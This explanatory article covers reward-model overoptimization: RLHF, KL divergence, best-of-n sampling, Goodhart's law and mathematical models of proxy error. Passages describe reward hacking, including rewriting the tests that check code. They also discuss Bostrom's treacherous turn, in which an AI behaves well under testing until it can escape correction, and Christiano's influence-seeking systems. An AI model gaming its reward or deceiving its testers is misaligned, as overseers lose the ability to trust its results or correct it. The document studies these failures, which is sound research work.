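# Reward-model overoptimization: how the measurements compare with predictions based on Goodhart's law

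## Reward models and how optimization against them is measured

Developers train a reward model to predict which of a language model's answers people would prefer. They use one because they can't write a formula for helpfulness, and paying people to grade every answer produced in training would cost too much. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, or select its highest-scoring answers. The answers improve up to a point. Further optimization, called overoptimization, keeps raising the scores but makes the answers worse.

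The worry behind reward-model overoptimization is older than language models and is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's wording is more careful, since it concerns a correlation that held before anyone put pressure on it. Neither version specifies how quickly the measure fails as optimization increases, so a gradual decline and a sudden drop would both fit. Distinguishing between them requires measuring how strongly the measure was optimized and how the intended outcome changed.

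### From comparisons to a score

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They began with a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries written by people. This model is the initial policy, where "policy" means the model whose outputs are being optimized. They showed hired raters two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model on about 64,000 of these comparisons, then trained the policy against it using reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The cycle can be repeated with fresh summaries from the new policy.

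A comparison yields a winner and no score. The bridge from one to the other is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives every response a score r and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1 and e^−1 is about 0.37, so the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.95 when A scores 3 points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to fit these probabilities to raters' actual choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B.

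Only differences between rewards matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries, while other researchers use the initial policy's average score. A reward of 2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which zero point was used.

When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, a kind of text it had not trained on, it agreed with raters 66.5% of the time. Raters agreed with one another 66.9% of the time, so the model was close to the best any predictor could do. It was also biased toward longer summaries. When people edited a summary to make it both better and shorter, the reward model scored the edited version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while human judges chose it about three-quarters of the time. A bias of that size does little damage when the reward model only ranks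 ordinary summaries, but it can do more when an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest.

### Two ways to optimize

The simplest optimizer is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the initial policy, scores them all, and keeps the top one. It leaves the language model unchanged but takes n times the computation for each answer. The method can compete with training. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions using a web browser. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained by reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more web pages in 64 attempts than in one.

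Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead, in many small steps, each of which starts from the policy that the last step produced. Left to itself it can travel a long way from the initial policy, so developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the policy π trains on

R(y) = r(y) − β log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where y is a response, π₀ is the initial policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. A summary that the trained policy writes a hundred times as often as the initial policy did loses 4.6β. Stiennon and colleagues had two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in its own training. The second reason is a guard against overoptimization, since a reward model's scores deserve the least trust on text unlike anything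 in its data.

### KL divergence and the distance d

Averaged over the responses that the trained policy produces, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the two policies:

KL = average over y from π of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial policy is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In an example from OpenAI's post, responses are sampled from the initial policy until one falls in a set of acceptable responses. The KL divergence of this procedure from the initial policy is the negative logarithm of the set's probability. Accepting only the best 1% of responses therefore gives a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats, and each additional nat corresponds to an acceptable set about 2.7 times less probable.

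Best-of-n does something like taking the top 1/n of the distribution, so a first guess at its KL divergence would be log n. The exact calculation is short. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·u^(n−1), and KL is the average of the logarithm of that density, which works out to

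KL = log n − (n−1)/n

| n | log n | (n−1)/n | KL (nats) | d = √KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

The last column is the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used d as the horizontal axis of their curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and others have followed them. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For small changes, moving a policy twice as far roughly quadruples the KL divergence.

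With best-of-n, d grows very slowly as n increases. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much work but multiplies d by only 1.3. Doubling d from its value at n = 1,000 would take about 50 billion samples for every question. Best-of-n is therefore suited to studying mild optimization, and researchers normally use reinforcement learning to study stronger optimization.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the best-of-n formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, rather than the exact value many papers had assumed. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the good answer nearly every time, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. The paper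 also showed that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the single most likely response. The formula is therefore accurate when the n samples are almost certain to all be different, which is usually true of paragraph-length answers but not of yes-or-no answers.

A more practical difficulty is that the same KL divergence does not represent the same amount of optimization in reinforcement learning as in best-of-n. When Stiennon and colleagues compared the two methods at the same average reward, raters found the summaries about equally good, yet the policy trained by reinforcement learning had moved further in KL. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and warned against using KL to compare optimization across methods. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behavior a great deal with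 almost no increase in KL. It is therefore sound to plot results against d within one method, but not to plot best-of-n and reinforcement learning curves on the same d axis.

### The two curves

The vertical axis shows two scores, the proxy reward, which the optimizer maximizes, and the gold reward, which the experimenter treats as the truth. Human judgment would be the natural gold standard, but the differences between points on a curve are small, so each point needs many ratings, which quickly becomes expensive. Most experiments therefore use a larger, fixed reward model instead, as Gao and colleagues did. The large model labels the comparisons, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, the policy trains against the small model, and the large model scores the policy's outputs.

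In such a set-up, the experimenter can look up the exact "true" score at any point. But the large model's scores are true only by stipulation, and they are an imperfect measure of what people want. OpenAI's post makes the related point that raters' preferences can also fail to capture what matters.

A typical plot starts with both rewards at zero, where d is zero. As d grows, both rise, the proxy faster. The gold reward then peaks and falls, while the proxy keeps rising. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a recurring pattern in RLHF, in which a run looks healthy by its training reward after quality has already begun to fall. The proxy curve alone doesn't show where the peak was. The gap between the curves opens well before the peak, so a proxy can overstate the gains from training even while the gold reward is still rising. A policy some way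 past its peak may still be better than the one it started from.

Overoptimization resembles overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert separates the two by what the curves measure: overfitting curves show the same measure on different data, while overoptimization curves show different measures. An overoptimized policy may do very well on new prompts when the proxy scores it, so testing on held-out prompts exposes overfitting but can miss overoptimization completely. Overfitting can still play a part, because a reward model may have overfitted its own comparisons, which is one way a proxy becomes inaccurate.

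"Reward hacking" is a broader term than overoptimization, and writers use it loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists overoptimization among the synonyms and related terms for reward hacking. The survey applies "reward hacking" to any reward signal, learned or programmed, and to behavior ranging from padding answers to rewriting the tests that check a piece of code. Reward hacking in this sense is something a policy does, and one can see it in a single transcript, whereas overoptimization is a property of a curve, and seeing it requires two scores over a range of d. The curve can turn down because of one obvious trick or because of many slight distortions that no reader would notice, and its shape alone is not enough to tell which.

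### Where learned reward models remain in use

Much of the training behind recent gains in reasoning uses no learned reward model. When a task has a checkable answer, a program can compare the result with the known solution or run the code against tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible because flattery doesn't affect whether a test passes. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made checkable. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) puts creative writing and open-ended questions in the same category. Learned reward models and language-model judges can provide feedback on such tasks, but their scores are still proxies for what the developer intends.

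Technical reports on open models from 2026 show how developers divide training between verifiable rewards and reward models. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia used verifiable rewards in the main stage of reinforcement learning and RLHF in a later stage, aimed at instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it ran the two together, sending each sample to a checker or a reward model according to its task. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using checkers for logic and code. For tasks with no checkable answer, its developers used a reward model that reasons before it estimates the chance that a response would beat a fixed reference answer. They trained this model on preference pairs with much the same loss as older reward models. *GLM-5* (2026) describes combining programmed rules and two types of reward model within one stage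 of training.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested whether a learned reward model is still necessary. They trained copies of one small model with the same optimizer and the same number of prompts, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. A copy trained on chat prompts with a reward model solved 79.2% of the problems in a standard mathematics test set, almost as many as the 79.8% solved by a copy trained on mathematics with a checker. The difference was much larger on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests judged by a language model, where the chat-trained copy had a win rate of 61.2% and the mathematics-trained copy 29.9%, against 4.3% for the model before training.

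## What was predicted before the measurements

Most of the predictions about overoptimization date from 2014 to 2019, and few of them concern chatbots. Their authors had in mind AI systems far more capable than any that existed, pursuing in the real world whatever goal people had managed to give them. Their claims fall into six predictions about what happens as optimization of a proxy increases:

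- Gap: the proxy increasingly overstates true value.
- Decline: true value eventually falls.
- Severity: the loss leaves things worse than before optimization began, or has no floor.
- Abruptness: the loss comes suddenly.
- Capability: stronger optimizers do worse.
- Persistence: fixes only postpone the loss.

No prediction on the list implies the next, and the arguments for them differ.

### Selecting for error

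Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, made the most general argument in *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He used the example of an auction in which the item is worth $10 to everyone, and each bidder offers $10 plus or minus a random error. The bids are right on average, but the winning bid is probably too high, because the highest bidder is usually someone who erred upward. The same thing happens whenever people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

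Yudkowsky applied Goodhart's law to an AI that maximizes a function U, which its designers hoped would match their true values V. Options with a very high U tend to have a high V, but they also tend to be ones where U overestimates V. The AI can therefore select errors without intending to cheat, simply by looking for the largest U. This also happens with gradient ascent, which improves a solution in small steps instead of comparing options one by one, because it follows upward errors in U along with real improvements. Yudkowsky expected the problem to get worse as AI became more powerful, because a wider search has more chances to find an error.

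Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, model a metric as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Selecting for a high M therefore also tends to select for high noise. They call this effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable with any inexact metric. For example, an employer who hires the applicant with the best test score gets someone who is probably able but was probably also lucky on the day.

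A calculation shows how limited the damage is in this simple case. Let G and the noise be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and keep only the options with the highest M:

| Options kept | Average M | Average G | Correlation between M and G among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
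| Top 0.01% | 5.60 | 2.80 | 0.22 |

M overstates G by more in each successive row, and among the top 0.01% of options it is a poor guide to which are better, even though those options have the highest average G in the table. Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, that a target ceases to be a good measure, is about the last column, whereas the predicted decline is in average G, which never stops rising in this model. A proxy can therefore lose most of its information about G while optimizing it still raises G, so predicting a decline requires a further assumption about the errors.

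Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly worked out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse. He credited Scott Garrabrant with pointing out that, for correlated normal variables, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best strategy.

### Ways for true value to fall

True value can decline under optimization if some estimates are much less reliable than others. In an example on Arbital, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent estimates their value with a standard error of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their standard error is $100. Picking at random would lose $5 on average. Picking the action with the highest estimate selects a bad one about nine times in ten and loses about $17 on average. The estimates are unbiased and their errors are normally distributed, but the agent does worse than chance because the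 highest estimates usually come from the actions it knows least about. A reward model would pose the same problem if its errors were larger on unfamiliar text.

Regressional Goodhart is one of four mechanisms that Garrabrant distinguished in earlier work. In the other three, as Manheim and Garrabrant describe them, further optimization can do harm.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design range, so that measured speed no longer predicts damage in the usual way. A proxy can also fail because it simplifies the true relationship. Suppose true value is x − x²/20 and the proxy is just x. Between 0 and 1 the two never differ by more than 0.05, and a model fitted to data from that range could easily miss the difference. But true value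 peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to zero when x is 20, and is −15 when x is 30. The relationship is the same throughout, but the x²/20 term that the proxy omits becomes large as x grows.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades improves the metric without teaching them anything. In RLHF, an example would be padding a summary because the reward model favors length. Manheim and Garrabrant note that an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one while still being no worse than no intervention, and give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills.

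Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with aims of its own. The usual example, which may be legend, is that the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In the story, India ended up with more cobras than before, so the example also shows how severe the failure was. In RLHF, the adversarial label fits a policy that has its own aims and plans around the reward model. A policy that drifts toward padded answers because they score well is better described as causal or extremal Goodhart.

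Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got what he asked for and not what he wanted.

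The reason is usually competition for something scarce. Imagine a writer with ten hours to divide between checking facts and polishing prose, and an editor who judges only the prose. Every hour of checking leaves less time for polishing, so a writer who cares only about the editor's verdict does no checking. The argument is weaker where variables don't compete. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a reply on the Alignment Forum, objected that Russell's claim is not obviously true. The claim is likely to hold when maximizing pushes the scored variables to unusual values, but this is less clear when they need only take plausible ones. The distinction matters for RLHF because the KL penalty discourages improbable outputs, and so restrains both the properties that the reward model scores and those it ignores. Later theorems on omitted features make Russell's argument more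 precise.

### Extreme solutions and failed patches

In *Edge instantiation*, last edited in 2016, Yudkowsky combined Russell's point with his own argument about search. He predicted that for most goals people might "formalize or teach", the highest-scoring solution would be a weird extreme. His example is an AI trained to make people smile. Smaller smiles leave room for more of them, so the highest-scoring outcome is a universe filled with microscopic smiley faces. Because the prediction includes goals that people teach, it also covers learned goals, such as those in reward models.

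Arbital's *Context disaster* gives the severity prediction a definite threshold. Yudkowsky set the value of never running the AI at zero. He then considered a small set of plans, available to the AI while it is weak, and a larger set that it can carry out once it is stronger. In simplified form, the prediction is

V(plan with the highest U in the small set) > 0

V(plan with the highest U in the large set) < 0

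U is the same function in both lines, but the best way to produce smiles changes from pleasing people in the small set to giving them heroin, or something worse, in the large set. Yudkowsky listed several reasons to expect such a reversal, including that a goal learned from labeled data may fit only the kinds of options in the training data. This is also the standard worry about reward models. In an overoptimization experiment, the gold reward of the initial policy corresponds to his zero line.

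The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar case in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which John Danaher summarized for IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies. Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" refers to an AI satisfying its goal as the programmers stated it, but in a way they would hate. In his example, an AI told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask it to make people happy instead, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers.

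Danaher also quotes Yudkowsky's analogy for why a nearly correct goal might be almost worthless: dialing nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% like the person you wanted. The analogy is about how the outcome depends on the accuracy of the goal under very strong optimization. It doesn't cover what experimenters plot, which is how the outcome changes as a fixed, imperfect proxy is optimized more strongly.

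Bostrom's sequence of failed prohibitions is also an argument that the problem would persist, because each patch removes one extreme solution and the new maximum is at another extreme. Yudkowsky described a similar sequence, in which an AI has to fill a cauldron and floods the building. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other machines to carry the water. If they then award full marks for any cauldron containing four buckets of water, so that more water earns nothing, the AI can still raise the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by building extra machines in case one breaks.

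He expected subtler remedies to fail for the same reason. "The Optimizer's Curse" recommended discounting high estimates according to their uncertainty. He objected on Arbital that the discount relies on estimates of uncertainty, and a wide enough search will find the options where those estimates are wrong. An AI that is unsure about human values might be cautious for a while, but it would stop being cautious once it had learned all it could about the goal as written, even if that goal was a mistake.

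These arguments are easier to make for goals stated in a sentence than for goals learned from many thousands of comparisons. In the comments on *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to this part of Bostrom's book, one reader objected that an AI able to understand "make 10 paperclips" should also be able to understand an instruction to leave the rest of the world alone. Bostrom's general answer to such objections was that the AI might understand perfectly well what people meant and still pursue the goal it was given. That doesn't fully answer this objection, since the extra instruction would be part of the goal. Bostrom's answer applies better to RLHF, where a language model may understand fairly well what raters want but is trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

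### Sudden and slow failure

The argument about selecting for error doesn't imply a sudden loss. In the table of normal variables the gap widens steadily, and the curve x − x²/20 levels off and turns down gradually. Russell made no claim about how quickly the loss would happen. Manheim and Garrabrant didn't predict a sudden loss either, but one of their models allows for it. In that model, the goal equals the metric plus a term that differs above and below a threshold. If the term is much lower above the threshold, true value drops there.

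A wider range of options could produce a jump if a single harmful option with a very high score became available all at once. Yudkowsky's story about smiles is less sudden, because the AI first learns to tickle people, and its programmers notice and correct it.

The main argument for abruptness depends on deception. In what Bostrom called a treacherous turn, an AI realizes that its goal differs from the one its makers intended and that they would change it if they found out. It therefore behaves as they wish until they can no longer stop it. Its test results really would be good, but testers could learn very little from them. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compared the tests to asking a possible con man for five-dollar bills the day before a deal in which he could steal ten billion dollars. He would hand over the bills whether or not he planned to steal.

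In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop RLHF, describes both gradual and sudden failures. He distinguishes goals that are easy to measure, such as persuading someone, from goals that are hard to measure, such as helping that person work out what is true. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to achieve, because it can try huge numbers of strategies and keep those that work. He predicts that the measures and the goals will diverge over time. Police forces, for instance, will reduce complaints and make people feel safer, but eventually they will do it by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

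In the scenario Christiano called going out "with a whimper", people notice such problems and improve the measures, and this works for a while. As the systems grow more complex, repairing them becomes too hard for unaided human reasoning, and the repairs come to depend on the same kind of optimization. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time. The scenario includes decline, severity, capability and persistence, but the failure is largely gradual rather than abrupt.

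The sudden failure Christiano described, the "bang", begins with systems that seek influence. Training would tend to preserve them, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. They would be useful and look harmless until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock made it possible for many automated systems to fail together, with no way for people to recover. Behaving well would then no longer help the systems gain influence. Christiano expected smaller failures beforehand, but he warned that if people were good at fixing small ones, they might never see a medium-sized one.

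"Slow" and "sudden" in Christiano's essay refer to time, whereas an overoptimization curve has the distance d on its horizontal axis, so a decline can be sudden even if the curve is smooth. For example, if a company released a new model that was much further along the curve than the old one, its users would experience a sudden drop in quality.

### Capable agents and chatbots

The most alarming predictions depend on how capable the system is. Yudkowsky described edge instantiation as "much less severe for nonadvanced agents". Bostrom reserved the term "malignant failure" for failures that cause human extinction. *Superintelligence 12* points out that these failures leave no second try and presuppose that the designers have largely succeeded, since only an unprecedentedly competent agent could fail so badly. Bostrom also expected many other failures in which an AI doesn't do much. Christiano's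 influence-seekers need to understand the world in detail and be able to adapt their behavior to specific goals.

A chatbot in an overoptimization experiment satisfies few of these conditions. It can only write responses, and the worst outcome the experiment can measure is a terrible response. Best-of-n sampling limits it further, since the initial policy writes every candidate. A gentle decline in such an experiment is therefore no evidence against what Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected from advanced agents. A severe decline would be only weak evidence for it, because a policy can start writing nonsense without endangering anyone.

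The argument from selection does not require this condition. It applies to a choice between two chatbot answers as much as to a superintelligence, so reward models are a fair test of the predicted gap. They are also a fair test of the predicted decline if their errors are of a harmful kind.

Capability is harder to transfer, because "stronger optimizer" can mean at least three things. It can mean optimizing the same policy harder against the same proxy, which increases d, or using a larger language model as the policy. The early writers meant something somewhat different from both, a system that understands more and has more ways to act. Increasing d might do harm even if increasing model size does not, or the reverse.

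### What would count against each prediction

| Prediction | Who made it | Evidence against it in an experiment with a gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Yudkowsky on Arbital; Manheim and Garrabrant | The difference between proxy and gold reward stops growing as d increases |
| Decline | Yudkowsky on Arbital; Bostrom; Russell; Christiano; Manheim and Garrabrant as a possibility | Gold reward keeps rising or levels off under very strong optimization |
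| Severity | Yudkowsky; Bostrom; Christiano; Manheim and Garrabrant only in the cobra example | Gold reward falls but settles above the initial policy's level |
| Abruptness | Yudkowsky on Arbital and Bostrom, through the treacherous turn; Christiano in his sudden failure | Closely spaced measurements show a smooth fall that earlier points would have predicted |
| Capability | Yudkowsky on Arbital; Bostrom; Christiano; Manheim and Garrabrant | More capable policies lose no more gold reward than weaker ones against the same proxy |
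| Persistence | Yudkowsky; Bostrom; Christiano | A fix prevents the decline, and goes on preventing it when the optimizer is stronger |

Gap is the safest of the six predictions, since almost any imperfect proxy will show one. Decline is hard to refute because of the word "eventually". If gold reward is still level at the largest d an experimenter can reach, the peak may lie at a higher d. A fix that moves the peak to a higher d supports persistence, even though a developer who stops before the new peak would be right to call the fix a success.

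The prediction that these failures will persist is also hard to test. Yudkowsky expected them to be absent at first, or mild and apparently easy to patch, so that people who relied on experiments would wrongly conclude that they had solved them. We would therefore expect to see fixes that work on today's chatbots whether he was right or wrong, and such a fix is weak evidence either way until someone tries it on a much more capable system.

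The same difficulty applies to predictions of abrupt failure that rely on deception, since a treacherous turn would follow a long run of good results. A smooth curve is evidence against a sudden failure of the proxy within the measured range, but it is hardly any evidence that a system isn't waiting for its chance. Danaher complained that, on this view, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky replied on Arbital that this is true only of short-term evidence from outward behavior. He thought that a record of the system's own reasoning could be informative if the monitoring began early enough to catch its first intention to hide something.

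## What mathematical models say about the shape of the decline

Mathematical models of overoptimization differ mainly in their assumptions about the proxy's errors. Depending on those assumptions, true value keeps rising but more slowly than the proxy, peaks and then falls, or collapses.

### Independent normal noise

Let X be the true value of a response and Z the proxy's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Suppose that X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of zero. Among responses with a proxy reward of m, the average true value is

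E[X | X + Z = m] = m × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Gao and colleagues called this the regressional Goodhart identity. It follows from the standard rule for predicting one normal variable from another. The best prediction is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the known one. The covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X), because independent noise adds nothing to it.

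If the variances are equal, the ratio is 1/2, which is why the average true value in the earlier table of normal variables was always half the average proxy score. If the noise has four times the variance of the true value, the ratio drops to 1/5, so optimization still raises the true value, but inefficiently. No amount of noise can make the ratio negative, so noise of this kind can't cause a decline on its own.

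The relationship is also a straight line when plotted against the distance d. The policy that earns the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^(λ × proxy reward), where λ is the strength of optimization, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With normal variables, this shifts the distribution of proxy rewards upward without changing its spread. If X and Z both have a variance of 1, the KL divergence is m²/4, where m is now the average proxy reward. The average proxy reward is therefore 2d and the average true value is d. Both averages keep rising as d increases, so a gold curve that bends downward is evidence of some other kind of error.

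### Heavy-tailed error

Under a normal distribution, extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied what happens when they are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. Financial returns are a familiar example.

They proved that the two kinds of tail have opposite consequences for a policy that stays close to the initial one:

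- If the proxy reward is light-tailed under the initial policy, a small KL divergence allows only a small increase in average proxy reward.
- If it is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any limit on KL divergence, however low, some policy beats the target and stays within the limit.

If the true value is itself light-tailed, the average true value of these high-scoring policies ends up no higher than the initial policy's as their KL divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". The name overstates the result, since the optimized model is about as good as the initial one.

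The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a very high score t. Increase the total probability of all responses that score above t until it reaches c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the probability of everything else to compensate. Each of the favored responses scores more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(t)]

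where P(t) is the probability that the initial policy scores above t. In a heavy tail, log(1/P(t)) grows more slowly than t. The cost therefore shrinks toward zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or more.

Suppose P(t) = t^−2, and take t = 1,000,000 and c = 10. The initial policy produces a response with a proxy reward above t once in a trillion responses. The new policy produces one with probability 10/t, or once in 100,000, which is ten million times as often. The natural logarithm of ten million is about 16.1, so the KL divergence is at most 0.00001 × 16.1, or 0.00016 nats. The average proxy reward, however, rises by at least 10. If the proxy reward were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise its average by at most 0.018.

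On a plot against d, the proxy reward would rise by 10 at a distance of about 0.01, while the gold reward would hardly change. A KL penalty would do almost nothing to prevent this. But the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training would find it. Reinforcement learning improves a policy using responses the policy writes, and finding this one would require a response that appears once in a trillion attempts.

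Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, they think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case true value might grow too. They are more concerned about training that holds KL divergence at a fixed level. Suppose the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it writes an extreme one and how extreme that answer is. Making extreme answers more extreme raises KL divergence, which the policy can offset by writing them less often or by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. Once most of the reward comes from extreme answers, that fall in quality reduces reward by less. A bounded reward function would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and the open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed anyway.

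Heavy tails can also produce a gradual decline. Suppose we keep only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, instead of choosing the worst possible policy. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average true value of these responses returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does.

In a simple example, half of all responses have a true value of 1 and the other half have a true value of −1. Each response's score is its true value plus an independent error that is always at least 1 and exceeds any z > 1 with probability z^−2.

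| Proxy threshold | Responses kept | d | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 62.5% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 55.6% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 4.5% | 1.76 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.14 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 3.03 | 0.02 |

A low threshold mostly removes bad responses. To pass a threshold of 10, a good response needs an error above 9, which has a probability of 1/81, and a bad one needs an error above 11, which has a probability of 1/121. Good responses are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as bad ones. At a threshold of 100, they are only 4% more likely to pass, because nearly every response that passes does so because of a huge error. If the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average true value of the top 1% would be above 0.99.

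### Errors that depend on true value

The average true value in the table falls back to zero but never goes below it, because the error is independent of true value. A response with a higher true value needs a smaller error to reach any given proxy reward, and with independent error this makes it at least as likely to be selected. Independent error can therefore explain a growing gap and, with heavy tails, a decline, but it can't leave a policy worse, on average, than it was before selection.

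The most encouraging of these theorems also depends on independence. Kwa and colleagues proved that if true value has no upper limit, and both it and the error are light-tailed and independent, then average true value grows without limit as the KL penalty is reduced. Without independence, this can fail even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. In their counterexample, true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right except for responses with a true value between −1 and 1, where its error has a standard deviation of 2. A proxy reward of 10 could come from a response whose true value is 10, ten standard deviations from the mean, but it is far more likely to come from a mediocre response with an error of about five standard deviations. The average true value of responses selected for high proxy reward therefore stays below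 1, however high the threshold. If the errors had been equally large for the best responses, the average would have grown without limit.

A reward model's errors almost certainly depend on true value. For example, a reward model that favors length will overrate padded answers, and the same padding makes those answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues measured a decline even though open reward models look light-tailed. They also mention two other possible explanations, that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models or that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

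El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, introduced names for some of these outcomes. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which overoptimizing a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, added a benign case and gave each a definition in terms of the limit of very strong optimization:

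- Benign: the correlation between proxy and true value falls to zero among the selected options, but true value still goes to its maximum.
- Weak: average true value stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Strong: average true value falls to its minimum.

Independent normal noise is benign. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that it usually remains so if the noise and true value are correlated. With a covariance of c, the slope of true value against the proxy becomes

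(Var(X) + c) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2c)

They assume that true value varies more than the error, which makes the slope always positive. Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, it is −0.25 if true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4 and c is −1.5. True value then declines from the start, without first rising to a peak. When true value and the error are jointly normal, the relationship is a straight line, so a curve with a peak requires some departure from normality.

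In their example of the strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when true value is close to 0. True value averages 1 and can't go below 0. If we select for a proxy reward above a large threshold m, average true value falls to roughly 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. With m = 100, average true value is about 1/10,000 when b is 3 and about one-millionth when b is 4. A lighter tail therefore makes true value fall faster here, although a heavier tail does more damage when the error is independent of true value. This means that measuring the tail of a reward model is not enough to predict what optimization will do.

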